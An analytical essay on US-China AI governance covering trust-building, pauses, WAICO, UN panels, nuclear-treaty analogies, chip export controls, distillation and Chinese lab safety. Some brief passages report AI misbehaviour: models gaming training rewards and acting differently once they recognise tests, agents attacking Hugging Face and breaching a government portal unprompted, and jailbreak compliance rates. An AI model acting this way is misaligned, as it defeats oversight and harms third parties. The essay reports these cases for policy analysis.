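The evidence that Rendall and colleagues collected offers better support. Some systems already knowingly break the rules meant to constrain them when this earns them a reward in training. Advanced models can often tell when they are being tested, and sometimes behave differently as a result. The pilot trusts his aircraft because it flies in service as it flew in the tests. A developer lacks that assurance if a model behaves well because it has recognised a test.

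The argument therefore doesn't depend on the paradox. Confidence in a machine depends on testing, which takes time that a race does not allow. An executive who says "we can't afford to slow down" has admitted that he has less and less reason to trust the product. This doesn't establish Harari's stronger claim that the machine deserves less trust than the rival, which would require comparing the chance of losing control with the chance of foreign domination. In Katzke and Futerman's example, those chances were 10 and 20 per cent respectively, and a rational government accepted the risk from the machine.

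### Whether there is enough time

It took people a very long time to get from small bands to nations, and Harari does not claim that AI developers will wait. At Keio he said that people in American and Chinese companies had told him they could have AGI within five years, or even one. He also felt that the possibility of a global agreement on the risks had "evaporated" since the 2024 American election. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, which Rendall and colleagues cite, respondents gave even odds that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047, but estimated timelines have shortened sharply since. If AI does arrive that soon and the pessimists about diplomacy are also right, no one will be able to follow the advice to build trust first.

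The argument may need much less trust than Harari's language suggests. Each government would only have to think the other likely enough to keep one particular agreement, and the required likelihood falls as both become more worried about the technology. Inspections might lower it further. Katzke and Futerman expect trust to reinforce itself once an agreement exists, as each side watches the other comply.

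Some useful steps need hardly any trust. Rendall and colleagues observe that no country gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligent system, so a state that finds a way to keep AI under control has a reason to share it. The United States did something similar in the Cold War, when it told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Such sharing also signals that a government does not want a race. But methods that make a system obedient can also make it more useful to its owner, including a hostile one.

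This answer is reasonable, but it changes the argument from "trust first" to "start with what you can already agree on", which some critics of the trust-first school would happily accept. Rivals who share safety research are cooperating before they trust each other, and trust may not follow.

### When to stop waiting

A government that followed this advice would need to know when it had waited long enough. The trust threshold answers this in theory, but no one can measure whether China is 68 per cent likely to keep its word. A government that wanted to keep racing could always say that the other side had not yet earned its trust. A government that had paused might find that each new dispute over trade or Taiwan delayed its restart.

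Supporters can reply by making the length of the wait depend on safety. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. Roussel and colleagues model this proposal. Fudenberg and Koh's restrained firms follow a similar rule. The leading firm may go some way beyond what safety research can handle, but then pauses until safety or its rival catches up.

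A rule about safety is easier to write than a rule about trust, though scientists would still have to agree on what counts as safe, and Washington and Beijing would have to accept the same scientists' verdict. A safety rule also requires less trust, because the two governments need to trust each other only enough to wait while engineers learn how to control the technology.

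## The case for governance that includes every AI power, and its critics

A rule that makes developers wait until AI is safe protects nobody if one capable country ignores it. If American and European laboratories paused while a Chinese one built a system and lost control of it, the pause would only have changed where the accident began. Governments accept the general point. In the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, the United States, China and 27 other signatories agreed that many AI risks are "inherently international in nature". *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) collects this and other official statements from both countries.

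Supporters of universal governance also argue that a power with no say in the rules has little reason to follow them, and that it will see rules its rivals wrote without it as an attempt to hold it back.

These reasons don't all support the same arrangement. The danger from the most capable systems is a reason to bind the few states that could build them, not all 193 members of the United Nations. The case for including everyone else rests mostly on fairness, and partly on the spread of data centres to countries such as Malaysia. Outsiders can also have reason to comply with rules they had no say in. A Chinese company that sells software in the European Union has to obey the EU's AI Act, although Beijing had no vote on it. Exclusion matters most when the group has nothing the excluded power wants, or refuses to sell it.

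### China's proposals

China has been the most persistent advocate of universal rules among the major AI powers. Xi Jinping announced the founding text of this effort, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative*, in October 2023. It calls for all countries to have equal rights to develop and use AI "regardless of their size, strength, or social system". It also calls on developers to test systems according to their level of risk and keep them under human control, and it supports UN talks on an international institution to govern AI.

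The Initiative consists of appeals and principles, so it would not bind any state. Its appeals are more specific on trade than on military AI. On military AI, China asks major countries for a "prudent and responsible attitude", which any government could claim to have. On trade, it opposes "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' AI development and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply chain. A government that followed the text literally would have to lift its chip controls but could keep building autonomous weapons. China's own restrictions on rare earths for chipmaking would also be hard to defend under the text.

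In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang presented the Global AI Governance Action Plan at a conference in Shanghai. Its 13 points are recommendations on subjects ranging from data centres and energy use to technical standards and safety testing. Li also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), and 29 countries signed a treaty to establish it on 16 July 2026. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) listed eight more at the end of that month, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania, and EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) put the total at 38 in November.

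The Greek international law professor Magliveras (2026) goes through the WAICO agreement article by article. WAICO covers only civilian AI, which leaves out much of what Washington and Beijing fear in each other. Its members are supposed to coordinate their AI strategies, rules and technical standards, and help each other build capacity. The firmest duty he describes is to pay an annual contribution, on a scale borrowed from the Universal Postal Union. He mentions no inspections, limits on training or penalties, and a member can leave with a year's notice.

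A council of all the members decides by consensus. If consensus fails, two-thirds of those present and voting can decide, and two-thirds of the members make a quorum. With 38 members, 26 would be enough for a meeting, and 18 of them could carry a vote. Magliveras thinks the council might one day adopt legally binding principles without a new treaty, which would make those votes much more important.

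The agreement takes effect after three ratifications. China's legislature ratified it on 6 November 2026, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026), and Russia's government accepted it later that month. The Russian business site Клерк.ру, in *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ*, gives 26 November as the date the agreement takes effect, but it gives the same date for Russia's decree. It is therefore unclear whether WAICO yet exists in law.

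Any state may apply to join WAICO, but The Business Times' *Waico* notes that no G7 or EU country was among the 29 original signatories, so for now its membership is like a club's. China is trying to change that. UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico ahead of APEC summit* reports that in November China's ambassador in Washington invited the United States to join. Beijing gives up little by making the offer, because Washington would have one vote among 39 in an organisation with its headquarters in Shanghai.

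### What the United Nations can do

The UN has the membership that WAICO lacks. In August 2025 the General Assembly set the terms for two new bodies in resolution 79/325. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who summarise research on AI's opportunities and risks once a year. Their report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so they may warn governments that a type of model is dangerous but not recommend banning it. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting where governments, companies and researchers discuss civilian AI.

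The Dialogue first met in July 2026. The resolution provides for a co-chairs' summary rather than a negotiated agreement, so the session placed no new obligations on governments. Magliveras writes that the UN's initiatives cannot lead to binding law and that nobody at the UN is discussing a treaty.

The panel may be the more useful of the two. A pause that lasts until scientists agree on safety requires scientists whom Washington and Beijing both believe, and no other official body comes closer to providing them. But the General Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026 over American objections. The panel also can't compel companies to share their test results, so it must rely largely on what developers choose to publish.

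UN Secretary-General António Guterres spoke at WAICO's launch in favor of inclusion as a principle. According to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), he said AI cannot be governed by "a handful of countries or a handful of companies".

### A framework written by two powers

The American columnist Thomas Friedman envisions governance involving roughly a handful of countries. In a March 2025 New York Times column, which the Oman Observer ran as *Create a global architecture of trust, governance over AI* (2025), he urged Trump and Xi to meet at once and agree on how to control systems as capable as the smartest people. He drew on Craig Mundie, a former head of research and strategy at Microsoft, who describes such machines as a new species that people must learn to coexist with.

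Their argument is partly about trade. AI will soon be in every connected product, from cars to toasters. If the United States and China have no common standards for trusting it, each will suspect everything the other sells, as Washington suspected the Chinese video app TikTok. Friedman predicts that the two countries will end up trading only soybeans for soy sauce. An agreement would protect exports as well as lives, giving each government a selfish reason to sign.

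Friedman proposes that the two governments require "moral reasoning and embedded usage controls" inside advanced systems, to stop criminals from misusing them and to stop the systems from going rogue. This is more demanding than anything in the Chinese or UN texts, since it would change how companies build their products. It is also much vaguer, because the column does not explain how engineers would build such controls or how either country would check the other's. Beijing already worries about hidden security flaws in American chips, and it could see an American control inside every AI product as another one.

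The two governments would also have to agree on which moral values AI should follow. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in May 2026 that Washington would put "U.S. values" into AI practices and then "roll those out to the world", according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026). China, in its Initiative, insists on respect for each country's own laws and social system.

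### American objections

The Trump administration rejects the idea of a world authority for AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control and global governance" of AI. He argued that progress depends on sovereign nations and free citizens, not on bureaucratic management. Werbach (2025), in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, relates this attitude to a belief that AI is a winnable race. On this view, the best way to shape the world's AI is to have everyone run American models on American chips, and a UN body would only hinder that.

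Bessent's remark suggests that Washington objects less to worldwide rules than to a worldwide body that makes them. He also said that the United States and China would agree on practices to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. Rejecting a central authority does not rule out a deal with Beijing, and in September 2026 the administration agreed to regular talks on advanced AI.

Other critics object that rules acceptable to everyone will be too weak to help. Governments define "safe" differently. Wasil and Durgin quote Chinese security requirements that list AI output that "incites the subversion of state power" as a main risk, and that separately warn about models that deceive people or copy themselves. Democracies would not sign a safety standard that included the ban on subversion. Negotiators could leave out political speech and cover only narrower dangers, such as models that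 help to design pathogens. Such a treaty would be sensible, but it would do much less than advocates of universal governance usually promise.

Enforcement is harder still, because only the UN Security Council can impose sanctions that bind every member, and the United States and China can each veto them. A universal treaty that relied on the council could punish a small country for training a dangerous model, but not either of the two countries most likely to train one. The two powers would have to hold each other to the treaty by inspecting, retaliating or withholding something the other wanted, for example through export controls.

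### Whose interest universality serves

Some critics think the purpose of China's proposals is to weaken export controls. A contributor to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* reports the charge that Beijing will use AI talks as "performative cover" for complaints about chips, and concedes that it may be true. The Initiative's clause on coercive measures supports the charge, as does Xi's warning against stretching the concept of national security in AI. Xi gave the warning the day after the signing of the WAICO agreement, and The Business Times took it as a rebuttal of American policy.

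In *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), published by CEIAS, a Central European institute for Asian studies, Michael Caster of the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 accuses China of building parallel institutions to spread "cyber sovereignty", the doctrine that each state may govern its digital life largely free of international human rights law. Veronika Blablová, a researcher at the institute, is less alarmed. She sees WAICO mostly as a way to group together training and aid that China already provides to individual countries, though she thinks it could also give Beijing a standing group of supporters at the UN.

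A proposal can serve its author's interests and still be good, and American plans to spread American values also serve an American interest. A better test is whether China accepts limits on AI while the chip controls stay in place. It has done so once, in November 2024, two years after the controls began, when Xi and President Biden jointly affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement was short and unenforceable, and neither side gave up much, but Beijing did not demand chips in return.

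### Allied groupings

Club governance is the main alternative, and the United States has pursued it under both parties. In 2024 senators proposed a bill for a coalition of "like-minded countries" that would develop common AI standards and protect one another's research. Several governments also created a network of AI safety institutes, at first without China. Like-minded countries already share information and recognise each other's court judgments, so they can agree on detailed tests much faster than 193 states can. If the tests work, other countries may adopt them.

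The Trump administration has focused on supply chains instead. Its main grouping, Pax Silica, began in late 2025 to secure the materials and equipment behind AI and chips. According to *Китай предложил ЕС присоединиться к альянсу в сфере ИИ*, a report by the Azerbaijani outlet Зеркало.az that cites Brussels outlet Rapporteur, the European Commission has joined Pax Silica on behalf of the whole EU, and China has since invited the EU into WAICO. In Congress, the proposed MATCH Act would align allied controls on chipmaking equipment so that China could not turn to the Netherlands or Japan for equipment it cannot buy from the United States.

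These efforts strengthen the complaint that clubs are a form of containment. A coalition that shares safety tests could admit a Chinese laboratory that passed them, but one that exists to keep equipment away from China could not admit China without losing its purpose. The case for standards shared by like-minded countries is therefore stronger than the case for using Pax Silica as a substitute. Werbach writes that the administration has narrowed the safety institutes' work to cybersecurity and alignment (research on making AI do what its developers intend). He explains that people recognise that catastrophic harm in these areas could undermine national security.

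### Countries outside both camps

Most governments build no advanced AI and have had little say over it. In *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), a UN advisory body looked at seven prominent AI governance initiatives outside the UN and found that 118 countries, mostly developing ones, had joined none of them. Poor countries have long complained of similar exclusion in arms control and trade, where they have often been asked to sign texts that were already finished.

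Beijing presents itself as an advocate for developing countries. In a June 2026 article, People's Daily Online (2026) quoted Zhang Linghan, a Chinese law professor, who said that these countries face an "AI divide" because they have so little influence over the rules. The article blames the United States for dividing the world into blocs. As Chinese state media, it does not criticize China, but the complaint about influence applies to both powers. Bessent announced that the "two AI superpowers are going to start talking", and no other country was included. WAICO gives its members votes and access to training, but no say in how Chinese companies build their most capable models.

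Some of these countries have reason to resent Washington in particular. Indonesia and Brazil both signed the WAICO agreement in July 2026. Four months later, Washington extended its chip licensing to five countries, including both of them. The American suspicion of diversion may be justified, and there is no sign that joining WAICO prompted it. Still, an Indonesian official comparing an offer of training from Shanghai with a new licence requirement from Washington will find China more welcoming.

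### The Baruch Plan

The United States itself once proposed a world authority over a dangerous technology. In 1946, when it was the only country with atomic bombs, its delegate to the UN Atomic Energy Commission, Bernard Baruch, proposed that an international body own or manage every uranium mine and every plant that could make material for a bomb. The body would also have the right to inspect, and no country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for cheating. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only after this system was working.

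Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, then work out the controls. Moscow also insisted on keeping its veto. In December the commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could go no further without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

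Each sequence left one side exposed. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would open its mines and factories to inspectors while the Americans still had their bombs. If the scheme then collapsed, only the United States would know how to build more. Under Gromyko's plan, the Americans would destroy their weapons before any inspection could reveal that the Soviets were building their own.

The AI dispute is similar. The United States wants to discuss safety while keeping its advantage in chips, and China objects to the measures that preserve that advantage. Waiting for the two countries to trust each other does not settle which of them should act first.

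But the American advantage is far smaller this time. The Fudan researchers cite Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, which put the best American model only 2.7 per cent ahead of the best Chinese one in March 2026 on Arena, a ranking based on users' preferences. Such a ranking is a poor measure of dangerous abilities, and Bessent insists that China is substantially behind, but nobody claims an American monopoly. AI also has no stockpile to destroy, because anyone with a model's weights can copy them. And the people building advanced AI work mainly for private companies, not for a government that can offer their work to the UN.

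In 1946, Baruch and Gromyko each asked the other side for a very large concession at the start. An AI agreement is easier in this respect because governments can relax chip controls in small steps, such as licensing a few thousand processors or suspending a rule for a year, and restore the controls if the other side cheats. Washington and Beijing did something like this in November 2025, when each suspended a new set of restrictions. The order of concessions may also not have been the only reason the 1946 plans failed. Stalin already had a bomb programme under way and might have refused any plan that would have stopped it.

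### The Non-Proliferation Treaty and the suppliers' club

Two decades later, a less ambitious nuclear agreement succeeded. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970 and now includes nearly every state. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. The five countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967, China among them, kept their weapons and promised to negotiate towards disarmament. The other members promised never to acquire nuclear weapons and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect their nuclear material. In return, the treaty recognised their right to peaceful nuclear technology.

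In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The main exporters of nuclear technology responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 members. They agree on which materials and equipment to control and on the conditions for selling them. These guidelines are not legally binding, and countries that only buy have no vote. Developing countries have complained for decades that the group denies them technology that the Non-Proliferation Treaty promised, but almost all of them have stayed in the treaty.

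Universal rules and export restrictions can therefore exist together. The treaty even requires some restrictions, since it forbids members to supply nuclear material or specialised equipment to countries without nuclear weapons unless inspectors can keep track of it. Similarly, someone can support both universal AI rules and some chip controls. China's proposals call for both inclusion and an end to coercive measures, but inclusion does not depend on ending those measures.

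The chip controls have a different target from the nuclear ones, though. The Soviet Union helped found the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and China joined in 2004. These rivals agreed to deny third countries something they all already had. American chip controls target the other leading power, which makes them more like CoCom's Cold War restrictions. In a counterpart to the suppliers' group, the United States and China would decide together which chips and models to keep from everyone else. This would suit Bessent's wish to keep models from non-state actors, but it would give the 118 countries on the UN's list a new grievance.

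The treaty also depended on a clear line between states with nuclear weapons and states without them. A nuclear explosion is hard to hide, so diplomats could pick a date and count the states that had set one off by then. AI has no comparable event, and a limit on capability would need frequent revision as companies found cheaper ways to reach it. Neither leading power would accept the position of the countries that promised in 1970 not to acquire nuclear weapons. Both might sign a treaty that let them keep their most capable systems, but it would leave the race between them largely unchanged.

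## The case that security restrictions are necessary

If no treaty is likely to end the race between the United States and China, it matters who is ahead. People who want Washington to keep or tighten its controls have four reasons, which they often don't separate. First, American chips would strengthen China's military and its hackers. Second, a lead over China gives American companies time to make AI safe. Third, controls are hard to restore once lifted, so Washington shouldn't trade them for promises. Fourth, trust should follow good conduct, and they have seen little of that from China.

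Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, supports security restrictions but also calls for caution. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he argued that companies must slow how quickly they make AI more capable. He also asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and remote access, as Stan reported in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he wrote that the United States should pursue coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls".

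Beijing thought the two halves of this plan contradicted each other. According to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026), a Foreign Ministry spokesman complained of "fearmongering", and the state-run Global Times called the essay a Cold War playbook. Amodei saw no contradiction as early as February 2025, when he told the newsletter and podcast ChinaTalk that worrying about a race and supporting export controls "aren't really opposed".

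### Chips and weapons

A company that sells an AI chip for ranking videos cannot know whether the buyer will also use it to train a model that attacks foreign networks.

According to Anthropic's *2028*, a policy paper published in May 2026, China's armed forces already buy commercial Chinese AI systems, including models from the company DeepSeek that coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles and support cyber-attacks. The paper predicts that new abilities will spread quickly, since a government that controls a better model can deploy it within weeks. It also warns of repression at home, because dictators have always needed large numbers of people to watch and punish everyone else, and AI could do much of that work.

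Anthropic's example of a dangerous lead is its own model Mythos Preview, which finds software vulnerabilities and combines them into attacks. With its help, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. If a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, Chinese hackers could have found those bugs before anyone fixed them. China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, fears the same kind of threat to China. KPBS quotes his warning that "certain nations and organizations" can now find vulnerabilities on a large scale, which puts China's infrastructure at risk.

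The argument concentrates on chips because Washington can withhold them, while it has little control over China's supply of engineers, electricity or data. According to the Brazilian report *Anthropic propõe restrição à venda de chips à China* (2026), Amodei wrote in a July 2026 letter that China makes few advanced chips itself and therefore cannot build stronger models than America's without American chips. Testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, Chhabra (2025) called access to chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap.

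Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States needs strong AI but thinks Amodei leaves out most of the steps between a better model and a military victory. Amodei warns that China could dominate democracies with AI-driven drones. However well its models scored on benchmarks, China would still have to mine the minerals, build the factories, train the crews and get the drones to the battlefield. Bauschard wants to know which capability one side leads in, by how much, and whether the other side has a defence.

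This objection is stronger for drones than for hacking, because a cyber-attack needs no minerals or factories, and an attacker a few months ahead in finding vulnerabilities could do real damage before the defender caught up. But a government that accepts the cyber argument still has to decide where controls should begin. Nearly every computer has some military use, so the government must judge how much a given chip adds to what China can already do.

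### Time to make AI safe

Amodei thinks slowing down would have achieved little in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. He came to support a slowdown in 2026 because AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and because in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being asked to. He believes that an extra year or two of alignment work before models become critically powerful could greatly reduce the chance of disaster.

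Bauschard summarises the essay as arguing that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead of China. A seven-month lead would give American companies up to seven months for extra testing before a Chinese rival catches up, and controls that stretched the lead to eighteen months would give them up to eighteen. Anthropic hopes for a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028, and expects governments to become reluctant to regulate AI if the race is closer. *The Free World Must Prevail*, an earlier essay from Situational Awareness, also argued that every month of lead matters for safety.

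ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* suggests that caution would shrink the American lead less than this arithmetic implies. Chinese laboratories are about six or seven months behind, but would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American work. If American companies kept each finished model to themselves for another six months, Chinese companies would also have to wait six months longer to copy it, so the gap might barely change. Slowing development itself would shrink the lead but probably not eliminate it.

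That conclusion, which partly depends on China being short of chips, supports Amodei's position on slowing down. It also weakens the claim that the United States must get much further ahead before it can be careful. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* had argued in November 2025 that safety rules cost too little to threaten America's lead, which is based on far more computing power.

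A lead over China allows the United States to develop AI more cautiously, but doesn't guarantee that it will. Amodei wants to use the lead this way, while President Trump and David Sacks, his former AI adviser, want to preserve it. Two days after Amodei's essay appeared, Trump called efforts to slow AI part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States. According to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'*, he said that "whoever wins AI, wins". 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* quotes Sacks, who put the lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts".

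A longer lead might calm such people, or it might give them more to protect. Amodei responded in November by proposing legislation to limit the speed of AI development, and Anthropic took some first steps towards following the proposal voluntarily. Until Congress passes a similar law, controls can give companies more time for safety work, but nothing guarantees that they will use it that way.

### Commercial and political interests

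The restrictions that Amodei recommends would hurt Chinese laboratories, which compete with Anthropic. Anthropic's most difficult rivals give their models away. *Dario Amodei Says He's Not Against Open Models* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which anyone can download and which outranked most American models. Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, told the Global Times that Amodei wanted to protect his company's competitive advantage. People's Daily Online's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) carries that interview and one with Liu Shaoshan, a Shenzhen researcher who used to work with Amodei. Liu observes that a company becomes more valuable once people believe its product will decide the fate of nations. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at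 the time.

Xiao and Liu have a point, but Anthropic has also given up business for its position. In September 2025 it stopped serving companies majority-owned by entities in China and other restricted regions, wherever those companies operate. There are also commercial interests on the other side of the argument. In *The AI Race With China Is a Lie*, Woodhouse notes that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, plays down the Chinese threat and wants to sell China chips. Sacks has warned of Chinese victory while arguing that Nvidia should be free to sell Chinese companies all but its latest generation of chips.

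The current and former officials have interests too. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, worked on AI and chips at the State Department and the White House, according to ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod*, so he made his career in the policy area he is discussing. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent negotiates with Beijing on both trade and AI, and benefits from making competition and commerce sound compatible.

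None of this refutes their reasoning, which anyone can check. It matters more when Anthropic reports findings from its own customer records, because outsiders cannot check much of that.

### Chips for safety

Some people have suggested a "chips for safety" trade, in which the United States would relax its controls on advanced chips and China would commit to stronger AI safety measures. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, urges Washington to refuse, as it did in 2024, when the Chinese delegation came to the first official AI talks hoping to get the controls lifted. Singer is a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank. He supports talks on extreme risks but considers a grand bargain over AI competition neither realistic nor desirable.

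He doesn't argue the point at length, but the rest of his article suggests a reason. Both governments would suffer if criminals used a model to attack banks, so both already have a reason to test their models, and Washington would be rewarding China for protecting its own interests. His Carnegie colleague Matt Sheehan also expects self-interest to drive each side's safety decisions, as Bloomberg columnist Thorbecke reports in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (2026). Thorbecke wants the talks kept separate from the rest of the economic contest so that catastrophic risks don't become bargaining chips. A government that can trade safety measures for concessions has an incentive to withhold them until it is offered more.

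Beijing could also back out of the trade more easily than Washington could. Suppose Washington licensed 100,000 H200 chips in return for Beijing's promise to test every large model before release. If Beijing let the tests become a formality a year later, Washington might not notice for some time, and it could then cancel future shipments but not recover the first 100,000 chips.

Chipmaking machines would be an even riskier concession, because each one goes on producing chips. ChinaTalk's *The Case for DUV Controls* presents them as Washington's most important lever over the balance in AI. (DUV, or deep ultraviolet, is the light that many of these machines use to print circuits.)

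Releasing the chips in small instalments would reduce the problem, as would renting out remote access to computing power instead of selling hardware. Remote access is one of the easier concessions to reverse because it can be cut off, although the customer would keep any model it had already trained. Washington chose to restrict remote access in November 2026.

Describing the controls as leverage has a deeper problem. Leverage helps in a negotiation only if its owner is willing to trade it away, and Amodei and Singer both rule out giving up the controls. Anthropic has in mind a different kind of leverage, expecting that a commanding lead will make Beijing more willing to cooperate on AI governance and trade because China would be negotiating from weakness. That might work, but it gives China little reason to welcome the arrangement. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asks what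 cooperation on safety would look like to Beijing if the United States also restricts China's access to computing power.

Bessent's answer is to offer China information instead of chips. In a speech in New York on 10 November 2026, he said that the two governments expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models and to open a direct channel for serious incidents. He also warned his audience to "harbor no illusions" about the governments' differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He said the American aim in trade was to "de-risk, not to decouple". Six days later Washington released the rule on remote access, which his department had helped to write, so he evidently thought the US could talk to China and restrict it at the same time.

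### Distillation and smuggling

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Companies often do it, and it can be legitimate, for example when a laboratory uses its own large model to train a smaller one. The American complaint is that Chinese companies distill American models on an industrial scale and by deception.

Anthropic says that laboratories in China have opened thousands of fraudulent accounts to harvest its models' answers. In February 2026 it reported 16 million such exchanges, about 13 million of them by the Chinese company MiniMax. In September it attributed another 151 million to Alibaba. The figures, collected by ChinaTalk, show that the exchanges focused particularly on programming, a skill that helps both to build better AI and to attack computers. Also in September, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security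 Agency jointly warned of "aggressive, malicious" distillation by Chinese developers. Distillation means training one model on another's answers. China's Commerce Ministry called the charges groundless, said that many AI companies use distillation, and accused the United States of wanting a monopoly.

The ministry is right that distillation is common, but that doesn't answer the allegation about fake accounts. Anthropic produced its own count and has the most to gain from it, though a few of the sources it cites had no such motive. They include an article in a Chinese state-owned outlet that described distillation as a "back door" on which Chinese laboratories depend, and a former researcher at ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, who called it a shortcut. It is less clear whether the practice is illegal, and Anthropic itself has asked Congress to clarify that it is.

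Supporters of chip controls worry about distillation because it lets China build better models than its chips would otherwise allow. American companies now hide their models' detailed reasoning from customers and try to block suspicious requests. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that these defences have cut data harvesting by 90 to 99 per cent, although it expects attackers to find ways around them.

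The evidence of smuggling is more substantial but also more mixed. Federal prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the American server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting servers worth 2.5 billion dollars to China, though they still have to prove the charges in court. Anthropic also cites American officials and press reports that DeepSeek trained its latest model on banned chips. Its third example is that Alibaba and ByteDance train their main models on rented computers in Southeast Asian data centres. This is weaker evidence of bad faith, because Anthropic conceded in May 2026 that American export law did not reach the practice, although the Commerce Department has since claimed that its rules already covered some of it.

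China never promised to respect the chip controls. Smuggling breaks American law and distillation breaks companies' terms of service, but neither shows that Beijing would break an agreement it had signed. A closer test is the promise that Xi Jinping and President Obama exchanged in 2015 not to support hacking to steal commercial secrets. Security firms saw fewer Chinese intrusions for a while, but by late 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the promise.

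Smuggling and distillation are evidence of what Beijing tolerates. If the Chinese government can tell its citizens to uninstall Anthropic's models, it could presumably do more to stop companies from buying fake accounts to access them.

### Safety practice in Chinese laboratories

Amodei expects projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party to run "the alignment risks that US companies are carefully preventing". Critics often fault DeepSeek for publishing little about the safety of its V4 model. There is firmer evidence about an earlier DeepSeek model, R1-0528. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, tested it with a common jailbreaking technique, a way of phrasing requests to get past a model's safeguards. R1-0528 complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models tested. The centre belongs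 to the Commerce Department, which also runs the export controls, and this could bias its results, but only an enormous bias could produce that gap.

An independent assessment in April 2026 found a similar weakness in Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which refused far fewer requests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons than the leading American models did. Users who download a model can also remove any safeguards it has.

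Disclosure is still poor, though it may be improving. Anthropic notes that in 2025 only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results, and none had published results for those weapons. The research group Concordia AI later found that five of ten leading developers had reported results alongside at least one release in the past year. The two counts cover different sets of companies, so they don't establish a trend.

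Ryan Fedasiuk, an American analyst of Chinese technology policy, goes further and calls Chinese concern about safety performative. In *Why Is China Not Freaking Out about AGI?*, Hanania asks why the Chinese state, which routinely suppresses things it considers harmful, even video games, has not tried to slow AI research if it thinks the danger is real.

Chinese leaders may worry more about other dangers. In his essay, Chen Yixin warned that AI in hostile hands could threaten China's "political, institutional, and ideological security", a concern mainly about the party's hold on power. But Washington would also fail Hanania's test, because the government warns about powerful AI while the president refuses to slow it down.

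China's growing AI safety research is unlikely to be just for show. Concordia AI found that the monthly number of Chinese papers on the safety of the most advanced AI rose by about 60 per cent between June 2025 and April 2026. Thorbecke writes that official concern has shifted from what AI systems say to what they do. Shanghai AI Lab has built its own tests for extreme risks, and Singer reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, found the lab's results similar to his company's. This work shows that China has people who could run serious tests if companies or the government asked them to, but it doesn't show that Chinese products are safe, because companies can ignore good research.

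American practice also looks worse than Amodei's sentence suggests. The Hugging Face attack came from an American company's agents. According to VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government health data portal. Amodei admits that Anthropic has had similar, less severe incidents. American companies have the most capable systems and disclosed some of these failures themselves, while a Chinese company might have kept quiet. But a Chinese official who thinks trust should depend on conduct could cite these incidents too.

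### A rival that expects to stay behind

The last step of Amodei's plan is global coordination, which will need China's help. But he also wants controls that would "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese commentator on technology policy, calls this contradictory. A Chinese government that expects to remain in second place has less to gain from a pause, because a pause would keep it there.

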